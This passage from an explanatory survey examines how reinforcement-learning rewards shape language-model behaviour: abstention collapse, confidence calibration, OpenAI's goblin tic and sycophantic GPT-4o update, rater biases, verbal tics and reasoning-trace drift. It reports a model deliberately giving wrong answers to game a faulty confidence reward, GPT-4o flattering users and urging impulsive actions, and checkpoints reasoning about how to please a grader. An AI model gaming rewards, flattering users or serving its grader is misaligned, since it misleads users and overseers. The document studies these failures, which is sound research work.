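| Correctness reward (+1 or −1) | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The plain correctness reward produced the most correct answers and nearly eliminated abstention, while RLHF left abstention unchanged. The contrast also held on average across four benchmarks. The two models that Wei and colleagues trained abstained on at most 2% of questions after training on correctness, with or without documents, and on 7.5% to 21.5% after RLHF. Before training, they had abstained on 8.2% to 15.9%.

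Compared with the correctness reward, the three-valued reward halved the wrong answers but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. On the hardest questions, which almost no method answered correctly, the model abstained 84.5% of the time. Its abstention also transferred well to school mathematics, where it abstained on only 2.7% of problems and answered 84.6% correctly. The model trained by SFT to say "I don't know" abstained on 91.3% of the same problems.

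Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and +0.5, besides the neutral 0. If a correct answer earns 1, an error earns −1 and abstaining earns a, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being correct exceeds (1 + a)/2. The thresholds for rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 are therefore 25%, 50% and 75%, and abstention rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%. The researchers prefer the neutral setting because it had the highest truthfulness score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. That score gave the neutral setting an advantage because it also subtracts 1 for an error and gives no credit for abstaining. A hospital more concerned about errors might prefer the +0.5 setting, which had the lowest error rate (15.8%).

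Under this rule, hedging still doesn't change the reward unless the verifier misclassifies it as abstention. If a lenient verifier model counted "It might be Astana, but I'm not sure" as declining to answer, the reply would earn 0 whether or not it was right, so hedging would protect a weak guess from the penalty for a wrong answer.

### Collapse into abstention

A rational agent under the penalty rule answers whenever p, its probability of being correct, exceeds the threshold. But *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a trained network can end up refusing questions it would almost certainly get right.

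In one simulation, a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4.5, and declining earns 0, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 4.5/5.5, or 82%. Answering an easy question earns 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45 on average, and answering a hard one earns 0.2 − 3.6 = −3.4. The best policy answers only the easy questions and averages 0.225 across all questions. A policy that answers everything averages −1.475, so training starts with strong pressure to answer less. If each question had its own parameter, the model would learn to answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones. In a network, questions share parameters, so the pressure from hard questions also lowers the chance of answering easy ones.

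Once the model has almost stopped answering, it has trouble starting again. Let s be the probability that it answers, set by an adjustable number v through the logistic function, so that s = σ(v). The gradients of the two terms in the objective are

reward: s(1 − s) · (p − λ(1 − p))

KL penalty: −s(1 − s) · β(v − v₀)

where v₀ is the reference model's value of v. Both contain the factor s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. The reward for answering easy questions and the pull back towards the reference model therefore fade together. Meanwhile, the average reward climbs from −1.475 towards 0, so the training curve looks like progress.

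Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia. They restricted the first token of each reply to either "answer" or "refuse" and tracked 500 questions that the model could answer. The median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it hadn't lost the knowledge. In a control that removed only the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed, then recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

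GRPO also distorts the penalty λ, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose seven of eight replies abstain and one answers. If the answer is wrong, the mean reward is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is 0.331λ, so the answer's advantage is −2.65 whatever the value of λ. If it is right, its advantage is +2.65. The expected advantage of answering is therefore positive whenever p exceeds 50%. With λ = 4.5, training then encourages answers to questions where p is between 50% and 82%, although the rule was meant to produce abstention there. Discarding groups in which every reply abstains, as DAPO does, doesn't prevent the collapse, because those groups contributed no reward signal.

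The three-valued reward of Wei and colleagues did not cause collapse. Che and colleagues point out that it uses λ = 1, so GRPO's distortion changes nothing, and that collapse requires a training set on which answering every question loses points. When given documents, the Llama model started with more right answers than wrong ones. But without documents, Qwen2.5-7B started with more wrong answers than right ones on CRAG (48.1% against 30.6%) and still answered a third of the questions after training. If its training questions resembled the test, losing points on average is not enough to cause collapse. Che and colleagues chose their training mixture to meet the conditions for collapse and had the model decide whether to answer in a single token. They have not tested refusals that a model words freely.

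### Rewarding honest numbers

Che and colleagues recommend that the model always answer during training and also report its confidence. The developer can then withhold low-confidence answers in deployment and set the threshold to suit the use. This needs a reward that makes honest reporting the best strategy, which is the purpose of RLCR, the method that Damani and colleagues propose. If q is the stated confidence, the reward is

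correct answer: 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong answer: −q²

For a model that is right with probability p, the average is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q², which simplifies to

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q equals p, so the model gets the highest reward, p², by stating its confidence honestly. At p = 0.6, it gets 0.36 for saying 60% and 0.20 for claiming certainty. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

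RLCR's reward is a weighted average of the penalty rule over all thresholds. It can be understood as entering the same answer in many quizzes, each with a different threshold t and the matching penalty t/(1 − t). Stating 70% confidence means answering in every quiz with a threshold up to 70% and abstaining in the others. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that averaging over such quizzes always gives a reward under which honesty is best. RLCR gives each threshold a weight of 2(1 − t).

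On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly matched the accuracy of the plain correctness reward (62.1% against 63.0%) and cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03. On the six other tests, it cut the error from 0.46 to 0.21. Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to predict when the correctness-trained model was right. This approach reduced calibration error almost as much, to 0.07 and 0.24, but required running two large models.

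### Gaming a confidence reward

Small changes to the formula can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. Doubling the confidence term changes the honest model's average reward from p² to p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. A model with a 30% chance of being right averages −0.12 if it tries its best, but scores 0 if it gives an answer it knows to be wrong and states a confidence of 0. With a logarithmic confidence term, the deliberately wrong answer scores higher when p is below about 65%.

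Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B Instruct with several such rewards. The table gives the model's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA that they made by removing two sources at random.

| Reward for a correct answer; for a wrong one | Trying loses points when p is below | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1; 0 | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| 1 − (1 − q)²; −q² (RLCR) | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
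| 1 − 2(1 − q)²; −2q² | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| 1 + ln q; ln(1 − q) | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled term, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the arithmetic predicts. Some replies said "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both faulty rewards drove accuracy to almost zero. On an easier mathematics set, the doubled term did no visible harm, so a developer who tested only on that set would have missed the problem. When Tan and colleagues rewarded only calibration, accuracy was close to zero on every dataset.

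RLCR passes this test, but it weakens the incentive to improve on hard questions. If a model honestly reports its probability p of being correct, its expected reward rises at a rate of 2p as p increases, compared with a constant 1 under plain correctness. The incentive is therefore a fifth as strong at p = 0.1 and nearly twice as strong at p = 0.9. To address this, Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness a weight above 1. With a weight of 2, their 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%. However, they measured confidence from the model's internal state rather than from a number it wrote.

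*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that a model trained with RLCR averaged 56.5% accuracy on mathematics, against 60.4% for one trained on correctness alone. Most of that difference comes from the prompt, because the correctness-trained model also dropped to 57.4% when it had to state its confidence. Compared with that model under the same prompt, RLCR scored lower only on the two hardest benchmarks, both sets of AIME competition problems (32.8% against 40.0%, and 24.1% against 28.3%), and higher on the other three. The weaker incentive on hard questions could explain this pattern, although GRPO's rescaling of rewards makes the link uncertain.

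The paper's explanation is that the goals of accuracy and calibration conflict. Training for accuracy makes likely-correct answers more probable, and the model tends to be confident about those, so its average confidence rises. If the model is already overconfident, better calibration requires lowering that confidence. The paper's method, DCPO, uses a separate reward for each goal. The correctness reward changes only the probabilities of the reasoning and the answer, and the calibration reward changes only those of the confidence statement. The calibration reward compares the stated confidence with a weighted average of the answer's own correctness and the group's success rate. If two of eight answers are correct and the weights are equal, the target is 0.625 for a correct answer and 0.125 for a wrong one. DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.139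 for RLCR.

RLCR and DCPO reward a confidence score reported in a separate field, so a reply that says "The answer is definitely 42" and then reports 30% confidence isn't penalized for the word "definitely". The user won't know that the reported confidence is low unless the developer displays the score or trains the wording to match it.

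## Tone, formatting and favourite words

Habits such as overusing a particular word or complimenting the user usually spread because they happen to raise a score meant for something else, such as playfulness or user satisfaction. OpenAI has published accounts of two such cases in ChatGPT, one involving goblins and the other flattery.

### A reward that favored goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

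The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality. One option, "Nerdy", used a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the conversation) that asked for an enthusiastic mentor and "playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

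The system prompt explained part of the difference. To look for other causes, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher.

That reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions also rose without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. This could happen because all contexts share the same parameters. A language model gives every possible next token a number, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. Suppose training adds 1.1 to the number for "goblin" in every context. Because the word is rare, it becomes about three times as likely everywhere, going from 1 in 100 to 3 in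 100 under the Nerdy prompt and from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 without it.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's outputs as SFT examples, so a tic that reinforcement learning has made common can enter the next round of training as text to imitate. The SFT data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. The investigators identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

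OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

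OpenAI does not disclose what kind of scorer produced the Nerdy reward. It could have been a preference reward model trained on people's choices, or a language model that graded answers against a description of the personality. The case therefore shows that a reward for style can favor a word nobody asked for, but it does not show that human raters prefer answers that mention goblins. OpenAI also does not report how many datasets it audited, how large the score advantage was, or how often the words appeared in absolute terms. It does not report training a copy of the model without the reward, a comparison that would show how much of the habit the reward caused.

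Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how far such a habit spreads, using SFT instead of reinforcement learning. They trained two small models on answers that always included the word "goblin", each time under one of 15 system prompts, and then counted how often the word appeared under the other prompts. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but with some of the more distinctive prompts it stayed largely confined to the training prompt. Across this habit and three other behaviors, there was less spread when the training prompt moved the model's internal state further from its default. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

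Goblin mentions spread beyond the Nerdy persona more than one might expect from that evidence, given how distinctive the persona was. Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests a possible reason. They first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it to do so again under a persona. The gap between the goblin rate under that persona and the average rate under other prompts shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. Some of that drop is unsurprising, since the first stage had already taught the model to mention goblins without a persona, but the gap also shrank when the first stage taught a different behavior. If OpenAI's SFT data included goblins in ordinary answers, the effects of later training under the Nerdy prompt could have spread more easily to other prompts.

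### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company restored an earlier version within days. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

In a longer post-mortem on May 2, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the new reward had probably amplified the shift because user feedback can favor agreeable answers. The company also said that memory had made sycophancy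 worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

An invented example shows how adding a useful reward can weaken another one. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering answer 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.2 and 1.0. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.92 to 0.64. If it has 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.76 to 0.68. The flattering answer wins whenever the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

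OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem. Its offline evaluations looked good, and most results from a trial with a small group of users were positive. Thumbs ratings were among the measures the company used in such trials, so the trial could have shared the new reward's bias towards agreeable answers. No deployment test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. It has not published results from training with and without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from that reward.

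### Do raters prefer flattery?

The idea that preference training encourages sycophancy is older than the GPT-4o episode. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analyzed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views. They also found that people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

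A later test separates flattery from other features of an answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues generated 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and had GPT-4o make an answer to each one more flattering. GPT-4o then rewrote that version without the flattery, so that both answers in each pair were rewrites.

People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the four reward models chose it at a similar or slightly lower rate. On individual pairs, however, the models' choices differed from the human majority's 40.6% of the time. Random choices would differ 50% of the time, so the models were not much better than chance at predicting when people would choose flattery.

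Language models acting as judges showed a much stronger bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaced human raters with judges like these could train a more flattering model than the raters would have wanted. All three judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the questions were single-turn and in English. In a long conversation, flattery could become more welcome or more irritating.

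### Lists, bold type and vague claims

Lambert illustrates how preference training changes formatting by asking two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The SFT version answered in four paragraphs of plain prose. The version also trained with DPO wrote two paragraphs, then five numbered points with bold labels, a bulleted list of applications and a numbered list of challenges. Lambert notes that the two answers contained similar information, and that the second was longer even though the model's developers had used a form of DPO designed to control length.

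This is a single prompt, but larger samples also show a preference for lists. In the 2,500 training pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one of the two answers contained a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. By the earlier formula, that rate corresponds to a bonus of 0.64 points for using a list. If lists appear in 20% of the reference model's answers and β is 0.25, the exact solution raises their share to about 76%, provided nothing else about the answers affects the score.

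When Bharadwaj and colleagues added lists to otherwise similar answers, models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs. Reward models chose the list as often as people did, and disagreed with the human majority on only 12.6% of pairs. Lists are therefore a poor example of a reward model departing from its raters' preferences. If a trained policy uses too many lists, a better explanation is that optimization turned a common preference into near-universal use, even on questions where prose would be clearer.

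The reward models did misjudge what people wanted on vagueness, often favoring broad statements when people tended to prefer specific ones. One of the paper's examples contrasts a specific claim, that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and diabetes risk, with broad ones, that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. The researchers tested vagueness mostly on human-written questions about language-processing research. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove wrong, so they may have been penalized less often in the training data. Extra training pairs that penalized vague answers reduced the disagreement between the models and people by 22.8 points.

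Lambert objects to dismissing all this as "just style". He argues that presentation helps make an answer useful, and he attributes the popularity of Meta's Llama 3 chat models on a public comparison site partly to their being more succinct and fun than their rivals. He also describes developers who pursued chat scores too far, such as those of an early Qwen model, who reported that DPO improved people's ratings but lowered benchmark results.

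### Familiar phrasing

Raters may also favor wording simply because it is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They cite psychological findings that people tend to like familiar text and to judge text as more truthful when it is easy to process.

The test for this bias used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how probable each answer's tokens were under a base model. The answer with the more probable wording tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The fitted weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base. Matching on correctness does not rule out other causes, since a clear, well-organized answer may be both more helpful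 and easier for a base model to predict.

*Verbalized Sampling* then derives what such a bias would do to a policy. Suppose the reward is

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness. Substituting this into the exact solution gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp( r_true(x, y) / β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally useful, as jokes on the same subject might be, the last factor cancels and training raises each probability to the power γ. If a reference model tells four coffee jokes with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, a γ of 2 changes them to 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. With a γ of 5, the most likely joke rises to 79% and the least likely falls below 0.1%.

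The measured weight must be converted before it can be used in that formula, because the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer and the HelpSteer estimate uses the per-token average. For a 200-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals 0.57/200 on the total. With β at 0.1, γ would then be about 1.03, instead of the 6.7 given by the unconverted weight. This suggests that typicality bias should narrow long answers only slightly, unless the reward model exaggerates the bias, as reward models do with some other features.

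The narrowing is also partly reversible. When users ask for five jokes with their probabilities, instead of one joke, the models produce a wider range. In creative writing, this kind of prompt raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. The trained model can therefore still produce much of the variety that its default answers seldom show.

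If preference training passed on a bias toward familiar text, a trained model should also show that bias when judging other models' writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this on OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two open model families whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. Each checkpoint judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family, and the study measured how much its choice of the better story depended on how predictable the text was, with length held constant.

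After training, the models wrote more predictable stories, but when they judged stories, no model's estimated preference for predictable ones was even one percentage point higher than its base model's. With only ten writing prompts, the data can't rule out an increase of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. The results suggest that a model can learn to write predictably without learning to prefer predictable writing. They don't contradict the HelpSteer result, which concerns human raters.

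Length and display order influenced the trained judges more than they influenced the base models. When asked which story was "more creative", every trained judge failed a basic check that both base models passed. One preferred a story with its words scrambled to the original 87% of the time. If such a judge supplied the reward for creativity, training could favour nonsense.

### Favorite words and em dashes

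*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern that is only weakly tied to what the text needs to communicate. Detecting one requires comparing the text with writing for a similar purpose and audience, since "nuanced" fits a scientific abstract better than a recipe.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and Instruct versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 medical abstracts from their first halves. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the Instruct model 51.4 times. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The largest percentage increases are unreliable because the base model's counts are so small; 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in the whole sample. The 20 words with the largest increases also include "radar" and "theanine",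 which raters are unlikely to have favored. But of the 814 words that the Instruct model used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also more common in its text than in the real abstracts.

The two versions differ in SFT and safety training as well as preference training, so Juzek and Ward also tested whether people like the words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, one with many of the words and one with few, and recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters. They excluded nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, participants chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

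A win rate of 52.4% corresponds to a difference of about 0.1 points in a reward model, and that is for a whole set of favored words combined. For a bonus of 0.1 to make a single word 86 times as common, as "nuanced" became, β would have to be about 0.02. That is a plausible setting, but Juzek and Ward did not train a model on these choices. Their experiment shows that raters slightly prefer text with the favored words, but this preference may or may not account for the size of the increase.

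Other claims about RLHF and style have less evidence behind them. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines a figure of speech in which a writer corrects a phrase to strengthen it, as in "good, indeed excellent". The paper says RLHF is probably the decisive cause of its overuse, but acknowledges that it infers this from research on single words. It does not compare models before and after preference training.

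The em dash has attracted more attention. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) proposes that models learn to mark structure from web text written in markdown, a plain-text system for headings, lists and bold type. On this account, RLHF amplifies the habit, and models still use the em dash when a user asks for plain prose because it is also ordinary punctuation. Freeburg had twelve models write essays on everyday topics, first without restrictions and then with an instruction to avoid markdown.

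| Writer | Em dashes per 1,000 words, unrestricted | With markdown forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0 | 0 |
| Eight published essays by people | 3.23 (range 0.33 to 17.12) | – |

These figures show large differences between models, and that forbidding markdown does not always remove em dashes. They don't show that RLHF adds em dashes, because the models also differ in pretraining data, SFT data and much else, as Freeburg acknowledges. The only model compared before and after post-training, Llama 3.1 8B, used fewer em dashes afterwards. It wrote four in 8,186 words as a base model and none in 9,241 words as an Instruct model, and its markdown features fell from 28 to 5. The drop in em dashes could be due to chance. If both versions used them at the same rate,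 all four would appear in the base model's sample about 5% of the time.

Freeburg also concedes that the theory is hard to test, because it can explain both a high rate (post-training amplified the habit) and a low one (post-training suppressed it). A stronger test would compare the base and post-trained versions of a model that uses many em dashes, such as DeepSeek V3, whose developers have released both.

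*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a learned judge can reward repetitive wording. It measures how often a model's writing repeats runs of words. This score rose from 11.51 to 13.58 when Qwen3-4B trained against a judge that graded its writing with a rubric, a list of criteria. Some of the trained model's stories also contained stray symbols mid-sentence. With the paper's own method, which has the judge compare answers in pairs and introduces the criteria in stages, the score fell to 7.52.

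### Writing for an imagined grader

In all these cases, training makes a feature more common because answers with that feature score well. Reinforcement learning on coding or mathematics could affect style less directly. A model might learn a general strategy of working out what its grader likes and writing accordingly, then apply that strategy to features that never affected its reward.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from OpenAI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research tested for this strategy, which they call reward-seeking. In a simple example, they asked a late training checkpoint for a random odd number and included a stray block of data describing a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4.

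Models do not always treat claims in a prompt as true, so in the main experiment the researchers fine-tuned the model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks that described graders' preferences as established facts. In one set of documents, graders rewarded list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python), while another authority preferred ordinary loops. That authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. A second copy of the model trained on documents with the two preferences swapped.

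The measure of reward-seeking is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader likes them − rate when the grader dislikes them

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%. The 50-point gap means the model follows the grader over the other authority. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. If the documents merely made comprehensions more memorable, both rates would rise and the gap would stay near zero.

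Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints with no safety training from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3. For three neutral features of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow during training. The gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed comparatively flat, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The pattern was similar for honesty. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise not to use a certain tool. The late checkpoint's behavior depended much more than the early one's on whether it believed that graders rewarded honesty or task completion.

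To check the method, the researchers measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. They also trained three models to defer to the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the method correctly identified which authority each model deferred to.

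The coding results make an indirect effect on tone plausible. The invented graders checked code for correctness, but the model adjusted its style to the preferences it believed they had. A model that expected graders to like confident or friendly prose might write that way even if the verifier checked for neither.

But Højmark and colleagues did not measure warmth, flattery or any other conversational feature. They also planted the beliefs, so their results don't show what o3 would otherwise have believed about the prose graders like, or whether it would have applied such beliefs in ordinary chat. They tested checkpoints from before safety training, which could strengthen or weaken the tendency in a released model. Researchers could use the same method to test tone directly by teaching one copy of a model that graders like warm replies and users prefer curt ones, and teaching another copy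 the reverse.

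## Reasoning text that the correctness check does not read

A reasoning model writes a trace and then a final answer, and the verifier scores only the result it extracts from the final answer. For a prompt x, the chance of a correct result is

P(correct | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · P(correct | x, z)

where z runs over all the traces the policy might write. A trace affects the reward only through the second factor, the chance that it leads to a correct result. A tidy English proof and a page of private shorthand earn the same average reward if they succeed equally often.

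As with worked and terse answers, the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective favors the kinds of trace that succeed more often. However small β is, a more successful kind can gain on a less successful kind by at most the ratio of their success rates. Suppose that on a hard problem ordinary traces succeed 2% of the time and traces that recheck their work succeed 40% of the time. The rechecking traces can gain on the ordinary ones by a factor of up to 20, which would take them from 1% of all traces to about 17%. If a habit such as mixing two languages makes no difference to success, it gains nothing in the exact solution, although it could still spread as a side effect in a real training run.

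SFT shapes the trace directly, because the model learns to imitate example traces as well as example answers. A preference reward model scores whatever text the developer gives it. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1's helpfulness reward model scored only the final answer, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but the safety reward model scored both the trace and the answer.

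### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by applying GRPO directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no supervised fine-tuning. They used a template to instruct the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The reward combined an accuracy score and a format score for using the tags, with equal weight, so neither part scored the content of the reasoning. They left out learned reward models because they had found that models exploit them in long training runs.

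The KL penalty did little to keep the wording close to the base model's. Its coefficient was only 0.001, and every 400 steps the developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew longer throughout, perhaps partly because of GRPO's division by length. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the token limit from 32,768 to 65,536.

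Reflective words also became more common in the traces. Three experts chose ten such words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and their count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one trace, the model stopped partway through its algebra and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

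Longer traces tend to contain more of every word, so these counts don't show how much more often the model reconsidered per page of reasoning. The spike in "wait" also came around when the token limit doubled. And the base model's pretraining data included many reasoning traces, so reinforcement learning may have made an existing behavior common instead of creating a new one.

R1-Zero's traces were also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Guo and colleagues suggest that the switching came from the pretraining data, which was mostly in those two languages. The reward did not discourage switching, since a trace in both languages received the full score if the answer was correct.

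### The language-consistency reward

When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

If a trace for an English question has 1,000 words and 900 of them are English, it gets a score of 0.9. The developers added this score to the rest of the reward, so a trace received it whether or not the result was correct.

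Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the language reward. Without it, the model's traces mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward kept language consistency stable, with comparable performance on mathematics and slightly worse performance on coding. DeepSeek accepted the worse coding performance to make the traces more readable. Performance may have dropped because mixing languages helps the model reason, or only because a second reward interferes with the first. Results from one small model aren't enough to tell which.

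That model had learned a style from supervised fine-tuning on the readable examples DeepSeek wrote for R1, but its language still drifted once reinforcement learning began.

Those examples also make R1 a poor guide to what a correctness reward does on its own. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style, and a language model then rewrote more of them to match. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 more often writes "I", because the developers believed that users prefer reasoning in the first person. Guo and colleagues warn that this may lead users to trust the model too much, and say that R1's vivid reasoning mainly reflects their own design. An early version of R1 scored only 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero. They attribute the drop to the small number of examples, and later training reversed it.

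### Language drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as the distance between what people would write and what the model writes:

drift = E_x[ KL( P_human(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) ) ]

Here y is the result, and P_human is the distribution of traces and results that people would produce. Drift is large when the model gives little probability to text that people would write. The proofs use this definition, but the experiments use a substitute because nobody can compute P_human.

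The paper proves that drift has no upper limit under a plain correctness reward. A policy could shift its probability toward the trace people are least likely to write and still earn the same reward. Under SFT, drift has a finite limit because the policy must keep fitting a fixed set of examples. These proofs concern what each method permits, not what it usually produces, and they leave out the KL penalty. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular SFT run may drift further than a particular RLVR run.

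Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and infer that developers may not be able to keep traces readable without losing performance. But their definition of drift covers results as well as traces. Suppose people get a result wrong 10% of the time, whichever trace they write, and a model writes the same traces but errs once in a million attempts. Its drift is about 1.06, and it grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, even though the traces haven't changed. Sullivan and Koller reply that if a trace once led to a wrong result and now leads to a right one, its meaning has changed. That may be true of a flawed argument, but it is less convincing for a slip in copying the last line, which a model can avoid without becoming harder to read. They have not yet tested this claim by experiment.

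Their experiments compare SFT with RLVR on school mathematics problems, using base versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows some of the traces they chose as examples.

| Problem | After SFT | After RLVR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A groomer charges $100, less 30% (Llama) | "So the cost is 100 - 30 = $70" | "The total cost of the dog is $100." | "Dog" stands for the grooming |
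| Two fewer jewels than 25 (Llama) | "she has 25 - 2 = 23 jewels" | "which is 2 - 25 = 23" | Subtraction runs backwards |
| Dylan buys 38 chicken sausages (Gemma) | "He bought 38 + 44 = 82 sausages in all." | "Chicken sausages are 38." | The buyer disappears from the sentence |

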